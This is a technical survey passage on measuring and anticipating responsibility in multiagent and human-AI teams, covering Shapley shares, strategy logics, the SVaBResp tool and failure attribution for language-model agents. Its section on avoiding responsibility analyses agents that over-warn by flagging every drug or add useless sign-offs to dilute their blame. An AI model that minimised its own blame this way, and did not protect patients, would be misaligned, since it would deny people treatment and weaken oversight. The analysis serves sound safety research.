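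On the ward, dividing responsibility this way can hide a real difference in what the two members did. In the variant, if the pharmacist lets a harmful drug through, only the pair is strategically responsible, and the formula gives each member 1/2. Yet one of them saw the danger and said nothing, while the other had no decision to make. An investigator who saw only that no individual was responsible would know to look further, but might mistake two equal shares for a finding about each member.

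Some responsibility degrees of 0 are correct and should stay. If both of Mu and Najib's vehicles brake and crash anyway, each has a degree of 0 because neither could have done better. Their owners may still have to pay.

For avoidable harms, it may be more accurate to assign responsibility only to the group. *Joint responsibility without individual control* (2011) describes cases in which people are jointly responsible for an outcome that none of them controls, and argues that we cannot understand this as overlapping individual responsibility. On that view, an investigator can hold the pair responsible without working out each member's share. A court that needs compensation to be paid can still divide it equally, as long as nobody later cites the equal shares as evidence of what either party did wrong.

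## Choosing actions by the responsibility they may bring

An agent can also apply the tests for responsibility before it acts. For each plan it considers, it checks whether events could unfold so that an investigator would later hold it responsible. Researchers call this *responsibility anticipation*. The agent anticipates backward-looking responsibility, even though it checks in advance.

Anticipating responsibility for an outcome is different from having the task of preventing it. A porter who sees an unsafe drug on a trolley and could remove it anticipates responsibility for the harm if they walk past, even though checking drugs is not their job. Conversely, if a manager makes a nurse answerable for unflagged drugs but the nurse has no choice to make, the nurse anticipates no responsibility for them.

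### Planning without knowing what the others will do

In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker and colleagues describe a state by the facts true in it, such as "the first car has crossed". For each agent, action and fact, the model gives one condition under which the action makes the fact true and another under which it makes it false. These conditions can refer to what other agents do at the same moment. If one action would make a fact true and another would make it false, the fact keeps its old value. Such rules can be exponentially shorter than a table of every state and combination of actions.

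A plan is a fixed list of actions that does not react to events. An agent knows the rules but may be unsure of the starting state, and it treats any plan by the other agents as possible. It *anticipates* a kind of responsibility under its plan if it would bear that responsibility for at least one starting state it considers possible and one combination of the others' plans. This definition applies to active, passive and contributive responsibility. Active responsibility also has a stricter version, which requires the plan to guarantee the outcome from every starting state the agent considers possible.

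Suppose two cars at a junction can each move or wait at each of two steps, and they crash if both move at the same step. The first car anticipates passive responsibility for a crash under any plan in which it moves, because the second car might move at the same step and waiting would have avoided the collision. It can avoid this only by waiting at both steps, but then it is actively responsible for not getting across.

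Before the event, an agent anticipates contributive responsibility for an outcome exactly when it anticipates passive responsibility. Suppose an agent's plan could make it contributively responsible. Then the agent belongs to a group whose actions guarantee the outcome, though the actions of the other members alone do not. So there is a joint plan in which the other members act as before, the agent acts differently, and the outcome does not occur. If the agent returns to its original plan while everyone else follows this joint plan, the whole group acts as before and the outcome occurs. The agent alone could have prevented it, so the agent also anticipates passive responsibility under its original plan. The converse holds because passive responsibility always implies contributive responsibility.

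This leads to a theorem about coordination. If some joint plan could reach a shared goal, and no agent's plan makes it anticipate passive responsibility for missing that goal, the team reaches it. If the team failed, at least one agent would be contributively responsible for the avoidable failure, and would have anticipated passive responsibility for it. On the basic ward, the AI system can propose the safe drug, the pharmacist can flag and the nurse can heed flags. Each can work out alone that its plan carries no anticipated responsibility for harm, and together they keep the patient safe.

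The theorem does not help when no such plans exist. Suppose both cars must cross within the two steps without crashing. One has to go first and the other second, so they need a signal or a rule of the road to set the order. Without one, any plan a car picks could fail because of the other car's plan when a different plan would have succeeded, so every plan carries some anticipated responsibility.

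Checking whether a plan carries anticipated passive or contributive responsibility is NP-complete. A program can guess a starting state, the others' plans and a better alternative for the agent, then verify the guess quickly. In practice, planning software can run two copies of the model in which the others act identically, and search for a case where the outcome occurs in only one. Anticipated active responsibility can be checked with a polynomial number of calls to an NP solver. After the event, checking passive responsibility is again NP-complete, but the only bound for contributive responsibility is Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP, because the program has to guess a coalition and then rule out every response by outsiders. Contributive responsibility may therefore be easier to foresee than to establish afterwards.

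### Strategies and excuses

*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* uses strategies instead of fixed plans, which do not suit a nurse who has to respond to flags. LTLf is linear temporal logic over finite traces, which are sequences of events that end. The model contains one agent and an *environment*, which stands for everyone and everything else. An *environment specification* states what the agent can rely on, for example that the nurse heeds every flag.

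An agent bears ordinary passive responsibility for an outcome if another strategy would have avoided it against the same environment strategy. *Inexcusable* passive responsibility also requires that the other strategy *dominate* the one the agent chose, meaning that it avoids the outcome in every case where the chosen one does. The agent then cannot excuse its choice by saying it did not know what the environment would do.

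For example, a robot must make sure a plant gets water exactly once in a day. It waters the plant in the morning, and rain falls in the evening. The robot is passively responsible for the failure, since doing nothing would have worked. But it has an excuse, because on a dry day doing nothing would have left the plant without water. *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf*, a later version of the work by De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, calls the two notions weak and strong passive responsibility.

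Because investigators often lack evidence of how the environment would have reacted, the 2024 paper also defines responsibility on a *history*. An agent is responsible on a history if it would be responsible under at least one environment strategy that fits that history, so doubt counts against the agent. A pharmacist who let an unsafe drug through counts as passively responsible because the nurse might have heeded a flag, even if this nurse always ignores flags. Anticipating responsibility means applying the same test before there is any history. The timing makes no difference for active responsibility, because its definition already covers everything the environment could do.

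These questions reduce to problems in *strategy synthesis*, the automatic construction of strategies that meet a specification. A strategy is *dominant* if it does at least as well as every other strategy in every case, and *best-effort* if no other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some.

| The agent anticipates | Exactly when its strategy | Complexity in the outcome formula | Complexity in the environment specification |
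|---|---|---|---|
| Passive responsibility | Is not dominant for avoiding the outcome | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Inexcusable passive responsibility | Is not best-effort for avoiding the outcome | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Active responsibility | Guarantees the outcome, when another strategy might have avoided it | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

A PSPACE problem needs memory that grows polynomially with the input. A 2EXPTIME problem can need time that grows as an exponential of an exponential. It can take this long because the algorithms turn a formula into a deterministic automaton, which can be doubly exponential in the formula's size. The time grows only polynomially with the size of the agent's strategy and, after the event, with the length of the history. Constructing a strategy that avoids anticipated responsibility, instead of checking a given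 one, is 2EXPTIME-complete. A short list of assumptions about colleagues therefore matters more for feasibility than a short incident log.

To test for dominance, the algorithm searches for two plays against the same environment strategy, one in which the agent's strategy leads to the outcome and another in which a different strategy avoids it. To test for best effort, it classifies each point in a play as won, lost or open. A best-effort strategy must secure the result from every won point and keep success possible from every open one.

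A best-effort strategy always exists, even when no dominant one does, so an agent can always avoid inexcusable responsibility. Every best-effort strategy guarantees success if any strategy does, and is dominant if a dominant strategy exists. For these reasons, the 2024 paper argues that inexcusable passive responsibility is the most useful of the three notions for choosing a strategy.

In the variant with two kinds of patient, the AI system anticipates passive responsibility whichever drug it proposes. It does not anticipate inexcusable responsibility for either drug, because each is right for some patients. Like the negligence score of Hiller and colleagues, inexcusable responsibility therefore has the drawback that it can leave nobody responsible for an avoidable harm.

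### Trading reward against responsibility

In the methods described so far, an agent either anticipates responsibility or does not. With probabilities, it can weigh a degree of responsibility against other goals. *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu, Najib and Oren, 2025) measures active and passive responsibility separately, each as a ratio of probabilities. For example, two agents try to catch a ball and collide if both go for it. If each independently goes for it half the time, the probability of no collision is 3/4. This includes a probability of 1/4 that a given agent holds back while the other goes for the ball. Dividing 1/4 by 3/4 gives that agent a degree of 1/3 of passive responsibility for a collision.

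Mu and Najib replaced these ratios with their Shapley-based degree in PATL-SR, a probabilistic logic related to ATL. Its formulas can express that a coalition can keep the probability of an outcome below some bound or secure a certain expected reward, or that an agent's degree of responsibility under given strategies stays within a limit. All of these properties concern a bounded number of steps.

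Model checking for PATL-SR is in PSPACE. To compute a degree of responsibility, the program needs the value of every coalition. There are exponentially many coalitions, but each value takes polynomial time to compute, and the program can handle them one at a time and keep only a running total.

For choosing strategies, Mu and Najib define an agent's utility as

expected payoff − λ × degree of responsibility

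where λ sets how much responsibility counts. They then look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own. Finding one is also in PSPACE when the outcome is a simple safety or reachability property. Their own worked equilibrium uses degrees that contradict their definition (both are 0 when neither vehicle brakes, instead of 0.64 and 0.24), so the example here applies the definition afresh to their snowy junction.

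| First vehicle | Second vehicle | Probability of a crash | First vehicle's degree | Second vehicle's degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | Drives on | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Brakes | Drives on | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Drives on | Brakes | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Brakes | Brakes | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose driving on saves time worth 1 point, braking earns nothing, and an insurer pays for any damage. With λ = 1, both vehicles drive on, for utilities of 0.36 and 0.76, and they crash. With λ = 3, the first vehicle would get 1 − 3 × 0.64 = −0.92 by driving on, so it brakes. The second still drives on, for a utility of 0.76, and the risk of a crash falls to 0.2. When the first vehicle brakes, the second brakes too only if λ exceeds 12.5, because braking lowers its degree of responsibility by only 0.08.

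In equilibrium, the vehicle with the better brakes thus has to stop, which is sensible. But λ could rise from 3 to 12 without making anyone safer, so a designer has to check the resulting behaviour and cannot assume that a higher λ produces more caution.

### When avoiding responsibility is not avoiding harm

An agent that minimises its own responsibility will protect others only as far as doing so lowers its responsibility under the chosen definition. The ward example shows several ways in which minimising responsibility can fail to protect others. These follow from the definitions, and how often real systems would behave this way is an empirical question.

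Avoiding active responsibility is far too easy a requirement. Judged from the start of the play, even proposing the unsafe drug carries no active responsibility for harm, so an AI system that avoids only active responsibility has no reason to prefer the safe drug.

Suppose the AI system can also refer a case, leaving the pharmacist to choose the drug. Referring also carries no active responsibility for harm. But if the pharmacist chooses badly, the AI system is passively responsible, because a good proposal would have prevented the harm. Under the test for excuses, referral is inexcusable on the basic ward, because proposing the safe drug never leads to harm and referring might. In the variant, referral is a best-effort choice, because the pharmacist can see which kind of patient it is and the AI system cannot.

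That excuse is still too generous if the pharmacist is overloaded, because the definition treats a careful choice as possible, however unlikely it is at the end of a double shift. To remove the excuse, the model's builder needs either an environment specification that describes the workload or measured error rates.

Over-warning is harder to prevent. A pharmacist who flags every drug, safe or not, anticipates no passive responsibility for harm. If the nurse ignores the flag on an unsafe drug, not flagging it would not have prevented the harm. If the nurse heeds every flag, no patient is harmed, but none is treated either. The coordination theorem still holds in this case because the only shared goal was to avoid harm.

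Uncertainty makes this worse. If the pharmacist can never be quite sure that a drug is safe, letting any drug through carries some anticipated responsibility. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that counting only reasonably likely outcomes would be more intuitive, but their model cannot make that distinction. *Reasoning about group responsibility for exceeding risk threshold in one-shot games* provides one way to do this by holding agents responsible when the probability of a bad outcome is unacceptably high, whether or not the outcome occurs. A pharmacist could then let through a drug whose risk is below the threshold.

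The most direct remedy is to count missed treatment as an outcome too. Flagging only unsafe drugs then never does worse than flagging every drug, and it does better when the drug is safe and the nurse heeds flags, so flagging every drug becomes inexcusable.

Checking each outcome separately can overstate an agent's responsibility. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) describes a cleaning robot that can water the plants or empty the bins, but not both. If it does neither, separate checks make it responsible for both failures, even though it could have avoided only one. The paper therefore holds an agent responsible for a set of failures only if a single alternative would have avoided them all. On the ward, suppose the AI system proposes the unsafe drug and the nurse ignores the flag, so the patient is harmed and does not receive a safe drug.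 The AI system is responsible for both failures, because proposing the safe drug would have avoided both, while the nurse is responsible only for the harm.

A second outcome also gives the nurse an excuse. Ignoring a flag can cause harm, but heeding one can deprive a patient of a safe treatment, so neither choice dominates the other. The 2024 paper handles such cases using *regret*, the gap between the result and the best the agent could have achieved given what the others did. A strategy minimises both of the paper's forms of responsibility exactly when it minimises regret and no other strategy dominates it. If injury is ranked as worse than a lost treatment, the nurse should heed the flag, because the worst regret from heeding it is a lost treatment, while the worst from ignoring it is an injury.

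Over-warning also looks better in a model of one patient than it would over a whole shift. Suppose a nurse stops heeding flags after three false alarms. A pharmacist who flags everything is then passively responsible for a later injury, because selective flagging would have kept the nurse's attention. Flagging everything is inexcusable only if the environment specification rules out false alarms making the nurse more attentive. Otherwise the pharmacist can defend it by citing a hypothetical nurse who responds only to constant warnings.

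Minimising degrees of responsibility gives an agent a different incentive, to spread responsibility among more people. Because Shapley shares divide a fixed total, each added nurse who could stop an unsafe proposal but approves everything lowers the AI system's causal share of the harm. A system that minimises its share would therefore favour extra sign-offs even if they never catch an error. Adding nurses does not reduce the system's passive responsibility, because it could still have prevented the harm alone.

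Rewarding each agent for the team's outcome removes the benefit of sharing responsibility. At the snowy junction with λ = 1.5, both vehicles drive on and crash, because the first gets 1 − 1.5 × 0.64 = 0.04 by driving on and would get 0 by braking. If each vehicle's penalty is instead 1.5 times the full probability of a crash, then when the second drives on, the first gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 by driving on and −1.5 × 0.2 = −0.3 by braking. It therefore brakes, and the risk falls from 1 to 0.2. Braking lowers the risk by 0.8 but lowers the first vehicle's degree of responsibility by only 0.64, so the penalty based on responsibility was too small to make it brake.

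A team penalty also falls on members who did everything right, such as a pharmacist whose flag the nurse ignored. The penalty does not distort the pharmacist's choices, because flagging was still the best option. But treating it as a finding of fault would be unfair, so a hospital that trains software on the team's results should not reuse those penalties to decide who was to blame.

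## Computing responsibility with verification tools

The drug-error example is small enough to work through by hand, but a detailed model of a ward could have millions of states. A model checker can search such a model automatically. If it finds a play on which a property fails, it returns that play as a counterexample. The counterexample proves that harm is possible, but it can be very long, and most of its steps may have nothing to do with the failure.

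SVaBResp, a program from TU Dresden, takes a model, a property and a counterexample, and computes how responsible each part of the system is for the failure. Baier and colleagues describe the current version, from February 2026. It combines functions from earlier programs: *Tool to compute backward responsibility in transition systems using general power indices* (2024), Lehmann's *Tool to compute actor-based responsibility* (2024) and Lehmann's *Tool to compute responsibility using refinement* (2025).

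### One failure, from model to shares

SVaBResp reads models written in the language of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, but it accepts only models without probabilities. The basic ward looks like this:

```
mdp
module Ward
  turn : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 AI, 1 pharmacist, 2 nurse, 3 end
  unsafe : bool init false;
  harm : bool init false;

  [] turn=0 -> (turn'=1);                    // propose safe drug
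  [] turn=0 -> (turn'=1) & (unsafe'=true);   // propose unsafe drug
  [] turn=1 -> (turn'=2);                    // flag
  [] turn=1 -> (turn'=3) & (harm'=unsafe);   // let through
  [] turn=2 -> (turn'=3);                    // heed flag
  [] turn=2 -> (turn'=3) & (harm'=unsafe);   // ignore flag
  [] turn=3 -> true;
endmodule
```

Each line that starts with square brackets is a command, with its condition before the arrow and its effect after. If the conditions of two commands are both true, either may run. The property to check is G ¬harm.

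SVaBResp first prunes states that cannot matter, which are those with only one possible next state and those from which the result is the same whatever anyone does. This removes five of the ward model's eight states. The three that remain are the AI system's choice of drug, the pharmacist's choice about an unsafe drug and the nurse's choice about a flagged unsafe drug.

By default, each remaining state counts as a separate player. In larger models it makes sense to group states by actor. Here the variable "turn" defines the groups, and every state with turn = 1 belongs to the pharmacist.

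Suppose the counterexample is the play in which the AI system proposes the unsafe drug and the pharmacist lets it through. To test whether a coalition could have changed the result, SVaBResp *engraves* this play in the model. It deletes every move except the one that occurred in each state on the play controlled by someone outside the coalition, while coalition members keep all their moves.

Engraving fixes what the others did, but not what they would have done in states the play never reached. The nurse's choice belongs to such a state, because there was no flag. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices* (Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues, 2024) offers two readings of these unvisited states. On the pessimistic reading, everyone outside the coalition tries to bring about the failure, and on the optimistic reading, they try to prevent it.

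For each coalition, this gives a game between two players, one trying to keep the property true and the other trying to break it. The standard solution works backwards from harm. A state is lost if the opponent controls it and has a move to a lost state, or if the coalition controls it and all its moves lead to lost states. For example, when the coalition is the pharmacist alone, on the pessimistic reading, the nurse's state is lost because the opponent can ignore the flag. The pharmacist's state is then lost too, because letting the drug through leads to harm and flagging it leads to the nurse's state. The starting state is lost because engraving has left only the unsafe proposal.

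| Coalition | Prevents harm, pessimistic | Prevents harm, optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | No |
| Pharmacist | No | Yes |
| Nurse | No | No |
| Pharmacist and nurse | Yes | Yes |
| Any coalition with the AI system | Yes | Yes |

SVaBResp then computes the Shapley value of these results. On the pessimistic reading, the AI system gets 2/3 and the pharmacist and the nurse get 1/6 each. On the optimistic reading, the AI system and the pharmacist get 1/2 each and the nurse gets nothing. These match the causal shares for a nurse who would have ignored a flag and one who would have heeded it, respectively.

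The two readings are cruder for a bigger team, because each treats all the unvisited states alike. If the records show that one colleague would have helped and another would not, neither reading fits, and the modeller should build the known behaviour into the model by deleting the moves that conflict with it.

The pessimistic reading can assign responsibility even to bystanders. In an example from Baier and colleagues, Rebeca fits a window with ordinary glass when she could have used rock-proof glass, and Ada breaks it with a rock. Rebeca's share of the responsibility is 2/3 and Ada's is 1/6. Julia, who threw nothing, also gets 1/6 because she might have thrown a rock if Ada had not.

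Engraving also requires the play to do the same thing each time it visits a given state. For the properties SVaBResp handles, a model checker can always supply a counterexample that satisfies this requirement, but a real incident might violate it. A nurse might heed one flag and ignore an identical one an hour later. To engrave that incident, the modeller has to add information to the state that distinguishes the two moments, such as a count of the flags so far.

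PMC-Vis, a browser-based program for exploring models, can display the results. It draws the states as a graph above a plot with one line per state and one axis for each variable, property and responsibility value. A user can, for example, select all states with a responsibility value above 0.2 and see what else they have in common. PMC-Vis also highlights the responsible parts of the model's code.

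### Choosing the actors

The ward model has a variable that records whose turn it is, but most models do not. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier et al.) describes three ways to derive actors from the code.

*Module-based* actors follow the division of a PRISM program into modules, each with its own variables and commands. On a ward, each member of the team could have one module. Modules can also perform *shared actions* together, such as handing over a drug. In many states several modules could move, so the state does not belong to any one of them. The method therefore adds a scheduler, which picks the module or shared action that moves next. The scheduler and each shared action also become actors. Baier and colleagues prove that harm is reachable after this change if and only if it was reachable before.

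*Value-based* actors group all states in which some chosen variables have the same values, so they need not be people or machines. In one example, Ada drives from Malmö to Västerås without knowing the roads, and Rebeca knows the way but is very tired. They leave at 8:00 and have to arrive by 20:00. When the states are grouped by hour, only 8:00, 9:00, 10:00 and 13:00 have positive forward-looking shares, which can be computed without a counterexample. Rebeca can sleep the rest of the time because no other hour contains a decision that matters. A hospital could use the same method to work out when someone has to supervise an automated process, provided the model includes every decision that could go wrong.

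*Action-based* actors represent kinds of action, regardless of who performs them. The method splits each state into a series of choices about whether to make each action available. An action gets a share of responsibility if making it available can determine whether the property holds. This could show, for instance, whether a particular type of alert ever affects the result.

How a modeller writes down a choice can change who gets responsibility for it. In the dining philosophers problem, a standard test case in computer science, philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. In the original model, taking the left fork and taking the right fork are separate shared actions between a philosopher and a fork. By picking an action, the scheduler also picks the fork, so it gets a responsibility share of 1.00 and the philosophers get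 nothing. Baier and colleagues rewrote the model so that each philosopher first decides privately which fork to take, and takes it in a later step. The scheduler now decides only who acts next, so its share falls to 0.50 and the modules get the other 0.50. A similar change to a model of three generals cut the scheduler's share from 1.00 to 0.08.

The philosophers have the same forks to choose from in both versions. In the ward example, modelling "flag" and "let through" as two actions shared by the pharmacist and the nurse would transfer the pharmacist's responsibility to the scheduler in the same way. A pharmacist who saw the danger and did nothing would then seem not to be responsible.

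Grouping states by the wrong variable can also mislead. Baier and colleagues examined a protocol that sends a message in pieces over an unreliable channel and gives up after a fixed number of retries. In the counterexample, the first piece never gets through. When they grouped states by what the sender was doing, "waiting for an acknowledgement" got 2/3 of the responsibility, although the sender makes no choices while it waits. They then grouped states by what both the sender and the channel were doing, and every group with responsibility represented the start of transmission in the channel, when the channel can lose a piece and the sender happens to be waiting.

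### Why exact shares are hard to compute

Checking one coalition takes little computing time. If the property is that harm never occurs, the time grows only linearly with the number of states and transitions. Checking every coalition is harder because there are so many, and Baier and colleagues put the practical limit at roughly 30 actors, which can form about a billion coalitions. A huge model with a few actors is much easier. In tests with seven actors, the computing time grew roughly in proportion to the model's size as it increased from 50,000 to 500,000 states.

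The difficulty also depends on the reading and the kind of property. In the table, a *Büchi* property requires something to happen infinitely often, and *parity* properties are a more general class that includes Büchi properties.

| Property | Any share? Optimistic | Exact share, optimistic | Any share? Pessimistic | Exact share, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or reachability | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete | #P-complete |
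| Büchi | Polynomial time | In #P | NP-complete | #P-complete |
| Parity | In NP | In #P | NP-complete | #P-complete |

Deciding whether an actor has any share on the pessimistic reading is in NP because a program can guess a coalition, then check that it fails without the actor and succeeds once the actor joins. Computing the exact share is harder because it depends on every coalition to which the actor makes a difference. Problems that involve counting such solutions form the class #P. On the optimistic reading, shares are easy to compute for safety and reachability because anyone with a share could have prevented the failure alone. If there are five such actors, each gets 1/5.

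These results do not prove that computing exact shares must take exponential time. A polynomial-time method for the pessimistic reading would imply that P equals NP, which few researchers expect but nobody has ruled out. The results also describe the worst case, and many models are far from it.

To get around this difficulty, the Dresden researchers' programs can estimate shares by drawing coalitions at random and averaging the results. If the draws are independent and correctly weighted, 10,000 of them give an estimate within about 0.01 of the true share 95% of the time. However, sampling cannot show that a share is exactly zero. If an actor matters in only one coalition in a million, the sample will probably miss that coalition, so an investigator shouldn't rule someone out because their estimated share is zero.

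Hardware engineers took similar shortcuts earlier. The causal tool in IBM's RuleBase computes an approximate set of causes in a single pass and marks them on the failed run. Its running time depends on the length of the run and the formula, not on the size of the chip design. Chockler also describes a method in Intel's verification software that used approximate degrees of responsibility to decide which parts of a circuit to work out first, and did better than engineers choosing by hand. Chockler considers it intractable to compute degrees of responsibility in full for all but very small systems, but manageable to find only the most influential causes.

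### Refinement and the faulty centrifuge

In many large models, only a few states have any responsibility. Baier and colleagues use this in their *refinement* algorithm. It starts with all the states in one block, or all the actors if the user has grouped the states into actors. It then repeatedly splits any block that has more than one member and makes a difference to some coalition, until every block that makes a difference has a single member. Baier and colleagues prove that these members are exactly the ones with a positive share, so SVaBResp can ignore the rest when it computes the shares.

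The algorithm's speed depends mainly on where it splits a block. The most successful rules use the block's *frontier*. Some states are safe for a coalition only with the block's help. These states form a contested area, and the frontier is the set of the block's own states in that area that have a move out of it. For safety and reachability, at least one frontier state always has a share of the responsibility. When the algorithm split blocks at random, it exceeded the 60-second limit on all nine test models.

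These are some of the results with a single starting block, measured on a laptop:

| Model | Players after pruning | Players with a share | Checking all coalitions | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 22 | 22 | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| Railway station | 27 | 24 | 25.9 s | 7.7 s |
| Generals | 38 | 20 | Over 60 s | 1.0 s |
| Medical laboratory | 53 | 2 | Over 60 s | 23.1 s |
| Artificial model, about a million states | 332,999 | 1 | Over 60 s | 1.7 s |

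Refinement does not help with the philosophers because every player has a share of the responsibility. Three other models, which Baier and colleagues built as stress tests, still timed out with these settings. In one, only one of the many frontier states was responsible. This model timed out with one to three starting blocks, but took 0.07 seconds with four and 0.01 with five. The other two, one with a safety property and one with a reachability property, timed out with any number of starting blocks. One particular splitting rule solved each in under a third of a second, but the rule was different for each model. A user with a new model would have to find the right settings by trial and error.

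The laboratory model is the most realistic of these. Ten centrifuges test samples for infection by letting each sample soak into a test strip. Each minute, an infected sample advances 2 or 3 centimetres along the strip, and a clean one advances 0 or 1. After three minutes, the centrifuge reports an infection if the sample has soaked at least 4 centimetres of the strip. The property requires that the laboratory eventually processes all the samples and reports the correct number of clean and infected ones.

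A model checker found that there could be too many clean results. Finding the reason by hand would be laborious because the model has about 1.7 million states and hundreds of lines of code. Treating modules and shared actions as actors gives 53 players, which can form about nine quadrillion coalitions. Refinement reduced the 53 players to two. The whole computation took 23 to 30 seconds across tests and assigned half of the responsibility to the scheduler and half to Centrifuge 5.

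The code for Centrifuge 5 wrongly tested whether the elapsed time was *at most* three minutes instead of *exactly* three minutes, so the centrifuge could stop early. If it stops after one minute, an infected sample has soaked at most 3 centimetres of the strip, and the centrifuge reports it as clean.

The scheduler got half the responsibility, although it was not faulty, because it could have avoided the error by never sending a sample to Centrifuge 5. The shares reduced 53 suspects to two, and someone then had to read the code to find out which was faulty. This result is useful for debugging, but it would be a poor basis for discipline if the scheduler were a person who had no reason to distrust the machine.

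### Checks before relying on a share

Chance and hidden information in the ward variant cause particular trouble. Suppose drug A would harm the patient, the AI system proposes it and the pharmacist lets it through. The AI system cannot see which kind of patient it has, so its strategic share is 0. In SVaBResp's games, however, a move can depend on anything in the state, including the kind of patient. The AI system could then have prevented the harm alone by proposing drug B, and its pessimistic share is 2/3.

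The model cannot contain probabilities, so the modeller has to represent chance as an ordinary choice. If the modeller makes chance an actor, then under the optimistic reading chance, the AI system and the pharmacist each get 1/3 of the responsibility.

Grouping actors changes the Shapley shares and can even reduce an actor's share to zero. Suppose a pharmacist can stop a drug with the help of either of two nurses. If the modeller groups the pharmacist and the first nurse as "the day team", that team can stop the drug without the second nurse, whose share drops from 1/6 to 0.

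Before relying on a result, an investigator should therefore:

- check that the model places each choice with whoever makes it in reality, especially if a scheduler gets most of the responsibility;
- try more than one grouping, and confirm that every actor with a share has a real choice to make in the states concerned;
- compare what each actor can see in the model with what that person or system could see at the time;
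- report the pessimistic and optimistic shares together;
- analyse several counterexamples, since the shares apply to one play only (if the nurse ignores a flag, the pharmacist's share is 0 on both readings);
- correct the suspected fault in the model and run the model checker again.

The property needs checking too. "Every flag eventually leads to a review" is true on a ward where nobody ever raises a flag. Verification engineers call this a *vacuous* pass. Chockler cites IBM engineers who found that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously when they first checked a new hardware design. They also found that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's environment.

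### What other model checkers can verify

Most model checkers for multiagent systems are forward-looking and check what a coalition can guarantee. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) matches the main logics to the programs that check them, assuming that agents remember the whole play. MCMAS checks ATL in polynomial time. To find the smallest coalitions that can keep the patient safe, a user could check ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G ¬harm for each of the eight coalitions on the ward and keep the successful ones that contain no smaller successful coalition.

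ATL\* allows more complicated goals, such as "if the ward is staffed again and again, every flag eventually leads to a review". Checking ATL\* goals is 2EXPTIME-complete. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli's program, ATL\*AS, is the first for this logic. It also has a version for plays that end, which ran substantially faster in their tests and would suit an episode with one patient.

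Strategy logic can express more because its formulas can refer to individual strategies. A formula can describe one agent switching strategy while the others keep theirs, the comparison that causal responsibility requires. MCMAS-SLK checks a version of strategy logic, but no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time needed to check the full logic. MCMAS-SL[1G] checks a restricted form with the same theoretical complexity as ATL\*.

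Systems with hidden information need other programs, such as the experimental STV. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) cites several newer ones. STV+Reductions shrinks the model before checking it. NatSTV looks for "natural" strategies, which can be written as a short list of rules. These suit human team members, since a guarantee is of little use if it depends on a nurse following a rule with many exceptions. VITAMIN is another recent verifier for multiagent systems.

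PRISM-games extends PRISM to games with chance, and can compute how low a coalition can keep the probability of harm whatever the others do. It does not turn these probabilities into shares of responsibility. For the two vehicles at the snowy junction, a user could get the value of each of the four coalitions from a probabilistic model checker and work out the degrees by hand. The contributions Mu and Najib list are a definition, complexity results and a method for finding equilibria, but not a program that computes their degrees.

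*Towards Efficient Verification of Parallel Applications with Mc SimGrid* (Laurent, Jéron and Quinson, 2025) describes a tool that works without a model. Mc SimGrid runs real parallel programs and tries different orders of events. When it finds a bug, it searches for the *critical transition*, the step that separates correct runs from incorrect ones. On the ward, this would presumably be the moment when the pharmacist let the drug through, since the patient could still have been safe until then, although the pharmacist's pessimistic share for the same play is only 1/6. Mc SimGrid doesn't compute shares, and it can't rerun human actions such as a nurse's.

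| Question | Program | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Can this coalition prevent harm? | MCMAS, ATL\*AS | The user has to try each coalition |
| Can it do so with hidden information? | STV and its successors | Experimental; the problem is much harder |
| How far can it reduce the risk? | PRISM-games | Gives probabilities, not shares |
| What caused this failed run? | RuleBase | Made for hardware; approximate |
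| Who has what share of this failure? | SVaBResp | No probabilities or hidden information |
| Who has what share of a risk? | No dedicated program reported | – |
| Who deserves blame or praise? | No dedicated program reported | – |

The last two rows cover much of what investigators would want to know. The logics of blameworthiness, intention and praise seem to exist mainly as definitions and theorems. Responsibility anticipation is closer to practical use, because its questions reduce to problems that existing planning and strategy-synthesis programs can solve.

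None of the papers cited here reports a trial of these programs on a real human-AI team, although there may have been trials elsewhere. SVaBResp's test models are protocols, puzzles, a railway station and a laboratory of machines. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli used synthetic benchmarks and a model of a cyberattack. The closest to a human team member is the computer-simulated driver in Hajnorouzi and colleagues' work on automation. These papers therefore contain no evidence on whether investigators who use such tools reach better conclusions about people than those who don't.

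## Finding who failed in the logs of language-model agents

The methods described so far start from a model of what each agent could have done, which is rarely available for teams of language-model agents. In a typical team, an orchestrator splits a task into parts and gives them to other agents, which search the web, run code or check each other's work. The agents communicate in ordinary text, and after a failure the investigator has only a log of what they wrote and did. An agent could have written almost anything at each step, so nobody can list all its options in a tree like the ward's. It may also respond differently if rerun from the same point.

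*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can also fail silently, and that the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later. A traditional program, by contrast, raises an error at the point where it fails.

Most researchers have therefore stopped trying to model the team and instead have people or language models read the log of a failed run to identify the responsible agent and the step at which it made the decisive error. They call this task *failure attribution*.

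### What makes an error decisive

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error, and most later work uses its definition. The agents take turns, and Z(τ) is 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. To test an error that agent *i* made at step *t*, we replace that action with a correct one, keep all the earlier steps and adjust the later ones. The error is decisive if Z changes from 1 to 0. If a run contains several decisive errors, the failure is attributed to the earliest.

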